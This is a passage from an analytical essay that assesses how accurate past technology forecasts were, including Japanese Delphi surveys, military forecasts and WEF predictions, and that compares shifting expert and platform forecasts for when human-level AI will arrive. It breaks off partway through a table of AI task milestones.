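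The word "partly" makes a large difference. In *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, the Institute for Future Technology (2011), a Japanese research institute, gives the results of gradings about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Topics | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
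| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

These surveys would score between 10% and 28% if only fully realized forecasts counted as correct, and between 64% and 84% if partially realized ones counted too.

The share of fully realized topics fell with every survey. One likely reason is that the later surveys included more basic science, whose results are harder to schedule. Yokoo notes that technical problems also caused a growing share of the failures, while social obstacles and lack of demand were more common causes in the first two surveys. For a given survey, the fully realized share tends to rise as the years pass, but the share that isn't realized at all stays near 30%, which suggests that those topics were either out of reach or had stopped mattering.

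These figures show very little about how accurate the predicted dates were. The experts gave an expected year for each topic, but the panels didn't compare it with the actual year because it was often hard to tell when a topic had been realized. A topic expected in 1985 that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success.

In 1971 the experts expected a worldwide reservation system for transport and large hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. Both forecasts accurately described services that the internet later made ordinary. In 1992 they expected nearly every country to be connected by 2004 to an international ISDN network, which sends data over digital telephone lines. The internet made that network unnecessary, so the graders recorded a failure even though people could by then exchange data with most of the world.

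Medical forecasts erred in both directions. In the 1997 survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Just after they answered, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. Yokoo blames the survey's use of the median, which hides a minority that sees a breakthrough coming. Experts were too optimistic about treatments to stop cancer spreading. In the 1992 survey they expected them by 2007, but in the 2009–10 survey they expected a drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032.

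Realization rates also varied by field. They were generally high in medicine and the environment and low in transport and energy, according to NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys. The graders blamed technical problems for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine and health. Cost was another major obstacle in energy, transport and construction.

A newer grading, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Technology, 2023), covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The graders searched for published evidence, sent unclear cases to a network of experts, and settled the rest in meetings and interviews. They again judged about 70% of the topics to be at least partly realized. They included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier graders had found unrealized, which should have lowered the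 percentage. But they could mark a topic "partly realized" if its definition was unclear and it had come true to some extent, so vaguely worded topics could count toward the 70%.

The newest survey is the twelfth. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), the invitation to its first round, describes a survey of 836 topics in eight fields, looking ahead to 2055. NISTEP asked respondents how important each topic is, how Japan compares with other countries on it, and when they expect it to be realized. NISTEP published the results in May 2025, so it is too early to say much about their accuracy.

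### Military forecasts for 2020

The most favourable result comes from a United States Army Research Laboratory study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti collected predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an army study and a novel. They excluded statements that were too vague to judge and those about nuclear, chemical, biological, purely naval or purely aerial weapons, which left 81.

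Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally. This corresponds to level 8 on the nine-level readiness scale. They didn't require armies to have adopted the technology, because armies often wait for a war before buying one in quantity.

Ten senior civilian scientists from the Army graded the statements. Each had a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience, and could skip statements outside their expertise. They made 637 assessments, at least four for every statement, and could give partial credit between 0 and 1. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of averaging the scores, giving extra weight to the experts they considered most knowledgeable and to clear published evidence.

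The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and handling information did best, with 0.95 for sensing, 0.94 for cyber and electronic warfare, and 0.81 for command and control. Averages were lower for weapons that strike targets out of sight (0.75), protection (0.67), vehicles and aircraft (0.66), and weapons that strike visible targets (0.50). That last group could hardly have earned a perfect score, because it includes nearly opposite forecasts about lasers and electromagnetic guns. For example, one author expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected aircraft to carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft.

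Kott and Perconti also give two more generous totals. The total is 81% if every forecast that was at least half true counts as correct, and 89% if a forecast only needs to have pointed to a direction of research that has advanced and is still active. The 89% is poor evidence of accuracy, because an army can fund research on a weapon for thirty years without getting a usable one.

Their main rule was also easier to satisfy than it looks, because a technology didn't have to be new to count. One forecast, from a book published in 2000, was that a mortar round would be precision-guided, but the Swedish army had already introduced a guided mortar round called Strix in the mid-1990s. Anyone who listed the most advanced equipment of 1995 and predicted that it would still exist in 2020 would have scored well. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they didn't count the important technologies that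 appeared by 2020 but that no one on their list had predicted.

### Forecasts that name a year

The 14% result comes from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti, it covers forecasts that give a year for a particular event. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of its horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted year. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did. They removed forecasts beyond twenty years as outliers, so the 14% doesn't describe forecasts that look as far ahead as Kahn and Wiener's.

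This window widens with the horizon, so longer forecasts were allowed much larger errors. They still missed more often, which is strong evidence that predicted dates get less reliable the further ahead they are. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

It is harder to tell how much skill a 14% success rate represents. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that model convincing.

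William Halal runs TechCast, a project that asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. According to Kott and Perconti, Halal reported in 2013 that its ten-year forecasts had an average variance of +3/−1 years. That would be very accurate for such a demanding threshold. However, experts apparently also judged whether a technology had reached 30%, so the check was less independent than a comparison with sales data.

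An average error in years also makes a project look more accurate than it is if it leaves out technologies that haven't arrived. Suppose a project makes ten forecasts for 2020. Four of the technologies arrive, one a year early and the others one, two and three years late, and the other six still haven't arrived in 2024. The average delay of the four arrivals is 1.25 years. If the other six count as at least four years late, the average delay of all ten is at least 2.9 years and is still growing.

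A small study of mental health care did have a usable baseline. Kott and Perconti report that in 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would occur by 2011 and the other nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Guessing by coin toss would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the result is probably better than luck. But 18 predictions are too few to estimate the forecasters' accuracy precisely.

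### The "tipping points" of 2025

In 2015 the World Economic Forum published a survey of more than 800 executives and experts from information and communications technology. The respondents said when they expected each of 21 "tipping points" to occur, many of which had a numerical threshold. The table compares six of these with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Tipping point | Respondents who expected it by 2025 | What happened |
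|---|---|---|
| First robotic pharmacist in the United States | 87% | A San Francisco hospital pharmacy was using robots by 2011 |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 81% | About four in five people aged ten or over owned a mobile phone of any kind |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 79% | About 74% were online |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78% | A few thousand, among about 280 million vehicles |
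| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76% | None |
| 10% of global GDP is stored on blockchains | 58% | Cryptocurrencies were worth about $3 trillion, or less than 3% of a year's GDP |

Five of the six predictions had not come true, and the sixth, a robotic pharmacist, had arguably arrived before the survey. The misses differ greatly in size. Internet access fell 16 percentage points short, while the number of driverless cars would have had to be thousands of times larger for that prediction to come true.

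International Telecommunication Union data also provide a baseline for internet access. About 16% of the world's population was online in 2005 and about 40% in 2015. The same gain over the next decade would have brought the figure to 64% in 2025, which is closer to the actual 74% than the 90% that most respondents expected. There was also reason to doubt that growth would speed up enough to reach 90%, because people without a connection in 2015 were, on average, poorer and harder to reach than those who already had one.

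The survey's percentages are shares of respondents, so they can't be used to check calibration. If 79% of respondents expected a tipping point by 2025, each of them may have been nearly certain or have thought it only slightly more likely than not.

### Why the results differ so much

The table sets the studies side by side.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result | Main weakness |
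|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Varied | Fulfilled, or in the process | Under 50% | Counts unfinished developments |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967 | 33 | Average mark of 2 or lower from eight experts | About 45% | Marks mix occurrence with merit |
| Yokoo | 4,320 Japanese topics, 1971–1992 | Up to 30 | At least partly realized | About 70% | Ignores the predicted year |
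| Institute for Future Technology | 1,596 later Japanese topics | Up to 30 | At least partly realized | About 70% | Vague topics can earn credit |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts, 1991–2000 | 20–30 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% | Counts technology that already existed |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | 1–10; 11–20 | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39%; 14% | Doubtful baseline |
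| Halal | TechCast forecasts | About 10 | Error in the year of 30% adoption | +3/−1 years | Depends on treatment of missing technologies |
| Mental health study | 18 developments, 1981 | 30 | Correctly predicted to occur or not | 72% | Very small sample |
| World Economic Forum | Six of 21 tipping points, 2015 | 10 | Threshold met by 2025 | 1 of 6, already true in 2015 | Only a selection |

The scoring rule alone can produce most of this range. Japan's 1992 survey scores 10% if only full realization counts and 68% if partial realization also counts, with the same topics and graders. Rules also differ on early arrivals. If a technology predicted for 2020 arrived in 2001, Kott and Perconti would count a success, but Fye and colleagues would count a failure because the date was badly wrong. The rule Fye and colleagues use comes closest to measuring what a reader of a dated list wants to know.

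Some graders also choose which statements to include. Kott and Perconti assembled their own list from five sources and discarded whatever they couldn't judge, which was reasonable, but the discarded statements might have had a different success rate. Albright's experts, by contrast, had to judge all one hundred of Kahn and Wiener's innovations, including human hibernation. Of these studies, only the small mental health one had a convincing way to adjust for how difficult the forecasts were.

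Graders sometimes change forecasts when preparing them for scoring. Military writers often said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research on some problem went well. Kott and Perconti shortened such statements to a plain assertion that the technology would be available. This can unfairly count a cautious forecast as a failure when its condition isn't met. It can also give too much credit, since someone who called ten technologies possible and saw eight of them arrive would score 80% without having claimed that any of them would arrive.

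The mix of subjects also affects a list's score. Suppose forecasts about computing succeed 80% of the time and all others succeed 40% of the time. A list with one computing forecast in ten would score 44%, and a list with five in ten would score 60%, even if the same people wrote both.

The graders may also have a stake in the answer. Kott and Perconti, who conclude that long-range forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending, helped to lead an army laboratory, and their graders held leading technical posts in the Army. Japan's panels included researchers from the fields under review. This doesn't show that either group was biased, and insiders are more likely than outsiders to know about an obscure prototype. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil were outsiders, so they may have missed such prototypes. A panel of insiders and outsiders would make a result of 76% more convincing.

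### Is information technology easier to predict?

Two of the studies found that forecasts about information technology were much more accurate than the rest. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in the other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for the 38 forecasts about information and 0.65 for the 43 about physical effects. Of these, 36 information forecasts and 30 physical ones scored 0.5 or more, which they counted as valid. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. When they required a score above 0.5, only 32 and 27 forecasts passed, and the probability rose to about 3.5%. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers did better, but so did those about robots, which are partly physical machines.

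Japan's surveys only partly support the pattern. NISTEP reports that information and communications topics were fully realized at fairly high rates, but had no special advantage when partial realization was also counted. Medicine and the environment did at least as well on that broader measure. Transport and energy, which depend on large physical systems, did badly. The difference between medicine and energy is a reason not to treat "physical technology" as one category.

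Albright attributes the advantage to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers and communication equipment were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. Lower costs let more people experiment, their experiments created new uses, and the new uses paid for further improvement. This fits Farmer and Lafond's results, in which extrapolation worked best for technologies whose costs fall as fast as those of transistors. There was no comparable trend from which to forecast that people would hibernate for months.

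Physical systems also face more obstacles outside the laboratory than software does. In the Japanese surveys, a method for disposing of high-level nuclear waste missed its expected date of 2009 for social reasons, and cost held back many energy and transport projects. Software still needs customers and sometimes legal permission, but a company can distribute it without building a tunnel or finding a town that will accept a waste site.

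Engineers can also often provide the same information service in several ways, so broad forecasts about a service are safer than narrow forecasts about a method. Japan's experts were right to expect remote reservations and databanks, although they didn't foresee the internet. In the fourth and fifth surveys, graders attributed about 30% of all failures to the arrival of an alternative technology, and this reason was more common in electronics and communications than elsewhere. Some of information technology's advantage may therefore come from how people word their forecasts.

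The studies can't rule out the simpler explanation that the information forecasts were less ambitious. Business computers and communication satellites already existed in 1967, but nobody had put a person into months of hibernation. To separate predictability from ambition, a grader would need to know how likely informed people thought each forecast was at the time. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious".

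The advantage is also much weaker for widespread adoption. The World Economic Forum's respondents worked in information technology and were forecasting only ten years ahead, but most of them greatly overestimated how many people would be online or using smartphones. Forecasters can use falling prices to estimate roughly when someone with a given income will be able to afford a phone, but not when that person will have electricity, network coverage and a reason to buy one. Better computing doesn't guarantee better software either. In 1992, Japan's experts expected that by 2009 programmers would be able to develop large programs quickly and without errors. Yokoo lists this forecast among the failures and gives "technical difficulty" as the reason.

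## When is human-level AI expected, and how have the dates moved?

Most lists of breakthroughs leading to a singularity depend on human-level AI, which can do all or nearly all intellectual work as well as people. By Good's argument, such machines would produce many of the other breakthroughs, so an error in the predicted date of human-level AI would carry over to theirs. Published dates for human-level AI differ by more than a century, partly because forecasters disagree about what would count as human-level.

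### The early dates

Henry Adams predicted that progress would become infinitely fast by 2025, but the world economy grew by about 3% that year. Adams had extended his law to human thought, as Fisher and Severini note, but he did not have a thinking machine in mind. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 the leading commercial AI programs were still "expert systems", which applied hand-written rules to narrow problems such as checking computer orders.

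By 1970 Good had given a more specific forecast of 1993, give or take a decade, according to the *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. The list includes only forecasts that came with substantial reasoning. The table shows some of them, along with Simon's.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
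| Herbert Simon | 1965 | 1985 | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | 1993, give or take a decade | Failed |
| Hans Moravec | 1978 | About 1988, if software kept pace with hardware | Condition not met |
| David Waltz | 1988 | About 2037 | Open |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021, for the singularity | Failed |
| Peter Voss | 2007 | Within ten years, probably within five | Failed |
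| Shane Legg | 2009 | 2028 | Open |

None of the forecasts whose dates have passed came true, but this doesn't show that forecasters are usually too optimistic. Until somebody builds human-level AI, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong.

One entry on AI Impacts' list uses these failures as data. In 2013 Fallenstein and Mennen suggested estimating the remaining wait from how long people had already been trying. In the simplest version, if a field has worked for *s* years without success, the chance that the whole effort takes longer than *t* years is *s*/*t*. This chance falls to 50% when *t* is twice *s*, so the median remaining wait equals the time already spent. They counted about 60 years of AI research, which gave a median date of about 2073. Each further year without success moves that date two years later, so by 2026 it is about 2099. The rule is a useful baseline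 because it ignores everything else people know about AI. Anyone who gives a much earlier date needs other evidence that success is closer.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit, had collected them from the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a person's.

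Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's date if the prediction came from a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted. He also had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

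Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven of the 95 dates fell after 2100. The clearest pattern was a cluster of predictions that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. These made up 21 of the 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). One suggested explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their current career.

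Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had looked about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes as earlier ones. The similar horizons are weaker evidence for this than they first seem, because a prediction made in 2008 for 2028 has the same twenty-year horizon as a failed one made in 1965 for 1985, whether or not it turns out to be right. But people in 2008 knew far more about AI than people in 1965 did, so if both groups predicted much the same wait, their dates can't have depended heavily on what they knew.

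The collection also contains only what people chose to publish. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2150, or has no idea when to expect it, has less reason to write about it.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do poorly at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. People develop reliable judgement when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody can get that feedback on a machine that has never existed. They also distinguish between "grind", which is a known amount of work, and "insight", which requires a new idea. A project manager can estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to date the proof of a famous conjecture because they don't know which idea is missing. Forecasters who rely on computing power treat AI as grind, often without showing that no new insight is needed.

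Choosing the right expert is hard too. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field, would have looked like the most reliable source of their time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked AI researchers' claims in the 1960s, would have looked much less reliable, but he turned out to be far closer to the truth.

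### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who predicted that minds would be uploaded to computers tended to expect it around the time they turned seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly named this tendency the Maes–Garreau law, after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The suggested explanation is that people choose dates within their own lifetimes because they hope the breakthrough will save them.

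Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of their predictions. Only 12 (22%) put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would have fallen within that ten-year band by chance, so the data barely support the law.

They tested a strict version, in which the breakthrough arrives right at the end of the forecaster's life. A looser version, in which people prefer dates they will live to see, is harder to test, because a forty-year-old who says "in twenty years" fits it whether or not they have ever thought about death. Maes's observation also concerned mind uploading, which is more obviously connected with escaping death than human-level AI is.

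### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys can include researchers who would never have published a predicted date. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions have stayed nearly identical, so the answers can be compared over time.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the latest edition of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. It collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

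The main question asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". It also asks them to assume that science continues without serious disruption.

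Other respondents are asked when "full automation of labor" will arrive, meaning that machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | Years away | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | Late 2130s |
| Mid-2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
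| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts calculates the dates in the table by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year when the average reaches 50%. These dates are often called medians, but they aren't the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 80%, 60% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2040, although two of the three expect it sooner. The method takes account of everyone's uncertainty, but a few very doubtful people can make the date much later.

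The predicted date for all tasks changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it moved twelve years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, so respondents had new evidence. But AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023, so some of the change may reflect who was asked.

### Tasks or occupations

The 2022 survey put full automation 105 years after high-level machine intelligence, the 2023 survey put it 69 years after, and the 2024 survey 56 years after. The two questions should give similar dates, because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so on a strict reading full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

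AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possibility is that people answering the occupations question first consider particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a nursery teacher may think of more obstacles than someone asked about "every task". Respondents may also find it hard to ignore adoption when they think about jobs, even though they were told to.

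Forecast dates also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. Some respondents name the year by which they see a 50% chance of human-level AI, while others give the chance that it will arrive within a fixed number of years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by people, reports that this framing can shift the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Changes between editions of a survey are more informative than any single date, because the same wording affects each edition in roughly the same way.

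Together, the 2023 respondents also gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, twenty years before the date they gave for a 50% chance (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

### The latest forecasts side by side

Many recent forecasts use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means something close to human-level AI. Definitions of AGI differ enough to affect the predicted dates.

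The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). It published the panel's dates in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The Metaculus dates come from the platform's list of questions as of July 2026. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organization, published its latest forecast in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

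| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats a professional in the top 10% in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 for the median expert, 2047 for the median superforecaster |
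| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and a video game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
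| Some laboratory leaders, as reported by Sarma and colleagues | AGI, variously defined | Not stated | Within one to four years of early 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which makes them earlier than they would be without that condition. The median expert gave the condition an 80% chance of being met. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until later.

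Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. The institute's panel gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, although it only had to consider non-physical work and AI Impacts asked about every task, including plumbing and surgery. The panel also answered more than a year later, after much further progress. Part of the gap may come from the panel's question, which required AI to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation and most of the panel to agree that this had happened. But the two groups probably also expect AI to improve at different speeds.

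The event that the AI Futures Project forecasts is much narrower than human-level AI, because a system could take over AI research without being able to run a hospital or argue a case in court. Lifland and colleagues expect the wider abilities to follow quickly, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Some leaders of AI labs also predict when this narrower event will happen. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. Leaders like Clark can see unreleased systems, but their companies raise money on the expectation of rapid progress.

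Human-level AI has already arrived under a loose enough definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% said reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small and informal to show what researchers in general think.

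In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He forecasts adoption separately, with an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them.

### Which dates moved, and why

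Most published dates for human-level AI have moved closer over the past decade. Sarma and colleagues find this shift in expert surveys, on forecasting platforms and in models based on computing power. They report that Metaculus forecasters once put AGI about fifty years away, but by 2025 put it at about five. They consider the agreement stronger evidence because the methods are independent, but the methods are only partly independent, since researchers, Metaculus users and modellers all see the same product launches and test results.

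The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI systems that take over AI research in 2027 and improve themselves very rapidly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but that his median had already moved to 2028. The other authors' medians were later still. Many readers took the title as the team's central forecast.

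Progress in 2025 then disappointed people who had expected a sudden acceleration. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that by August AI systems might complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. They didn't, although progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that put the full automation of coding three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the change largely to the team's new assumption that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. The new model's central dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese trade article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

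By August 2026 the dates had moved slightly earlier again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also changed how they set the threshold for an automated coder. They had relied on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. Their preferred alternative uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and extrapolates the growth of uplift minus one. In an invented example, if uplift is 1.5, full automation corresponds to an uplift of 5, and uplift minus one doubles every six months, then uplift minus one has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or eighteen months. Uplift is closer to what the team wants to predict, but they still have to guess the threshold.

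The largest recent change in these forecasts followed a report by METR, a non-profit organization that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030, but both now say 2027.

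According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report on the grounds that it would help competitors, so outsiders can't check it. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for this kind of access. Mother Jones adds that even among people who worry most about AI, the consensus is that the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

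The estimate also relies on well-specified tests, which may differ from everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the influential forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time inside the company also grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released comparable figures. His findings and METR's could both be right if AI is improving quickly on clearly defined problems and more slowly on messy ones.

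### Healthy updating or earlier overconfidence?

Changing a predicted date isn't a fault in itself, since a forecaster who kept the same date through ten years of news would be ignoring evidence. The direction and size of the changes can help show whether the forecaster is learning or was too confident to begin with.

Good forecasters should not revise the chance that something happens by a given year in a predictable direction. If they expect to raise it next month, they should raise it now. The AI Impacts date for all tasks has moved earlier three times in a row. This could mean that researchers keep underestimating progress and correcting too slowly, but three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

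The passage of time should also push forecasts later, because each year without human-level AI rules out some of the earliest possible dates. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, the median wait would still have been 45 years in 2024, as it was in 2016, and the median date would have moved from 2061 to 2069. Instead, it moved to 2042. This supports the view that researchers responded to real evidence. Another possible explanation is that the 2016 date was never reliable, and the gap between respondents' forecasts for tasks and for occupations suggests that they still don't have firm views.

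The size of forecasters' revisions can also be tested. If forecasters follow Bayes' rule and start with a probability *p*, the squares of all their later changes, added up until the outcome is known, should average *p*(1 − *p*). For a starting probability of 50%, that is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50% to 20% and then to 70% has already reached 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 before the outcome is known. One such case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who regularly exceeds the average is overreacting to news. The test requires probabilities for the same event and the same year at each revision, so it can't be applied to a series of median dates alone.

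The AI Futures Project made a large revision to its forecast in November, after an acceleration to which Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance, as Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A large revision is the right response to such an unlikely event, and the team published its earlier forecasts, so anyone can see what changed. But the surprise may also mean that the earlier forecast was too narrow. The team may also have revised too far this time, since the low end of METR's range is a speed-up of 1.3, which some forecasters already expected.

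Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters reacted too late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but sees a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI will be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

The 2027 forecast will be due for grading within about a year, far sooner than most forecasts of human-level AI. A grader would have to judge what a company would prefer to do, because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers as a test. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if the laboratories do slow down, the grader will have to decide whether they slowed enough to set the forecast aside rather than mark it wrong.

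## Have AI milestones arrived earlier or later than predicted?

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked yet, but many narrower forecasts can. These cover test performance, such as the best score on a set of mathematics problems, and real-world use, such as the number of cities with driverless taxis. Between 2016 and 2022, forecasters mostly predicted that test results would come later than they did, while company executives predicted that widespread use would come sooner than it did. Forecasts made in 2025 partly reverse this pattern.

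### Tasks that AI researchers dated in 2016

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about 32 specific tasks as well as human-level AI. Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. The table shows seven of the tasks and the year by which the combined forecast gave each a 50% chance of being feasible.

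| Task | Predicted | Strongest early claim | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019: Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker | It didn't play a tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | 2019: AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players | It got data from the game directly and didn't reliably beat the very best |
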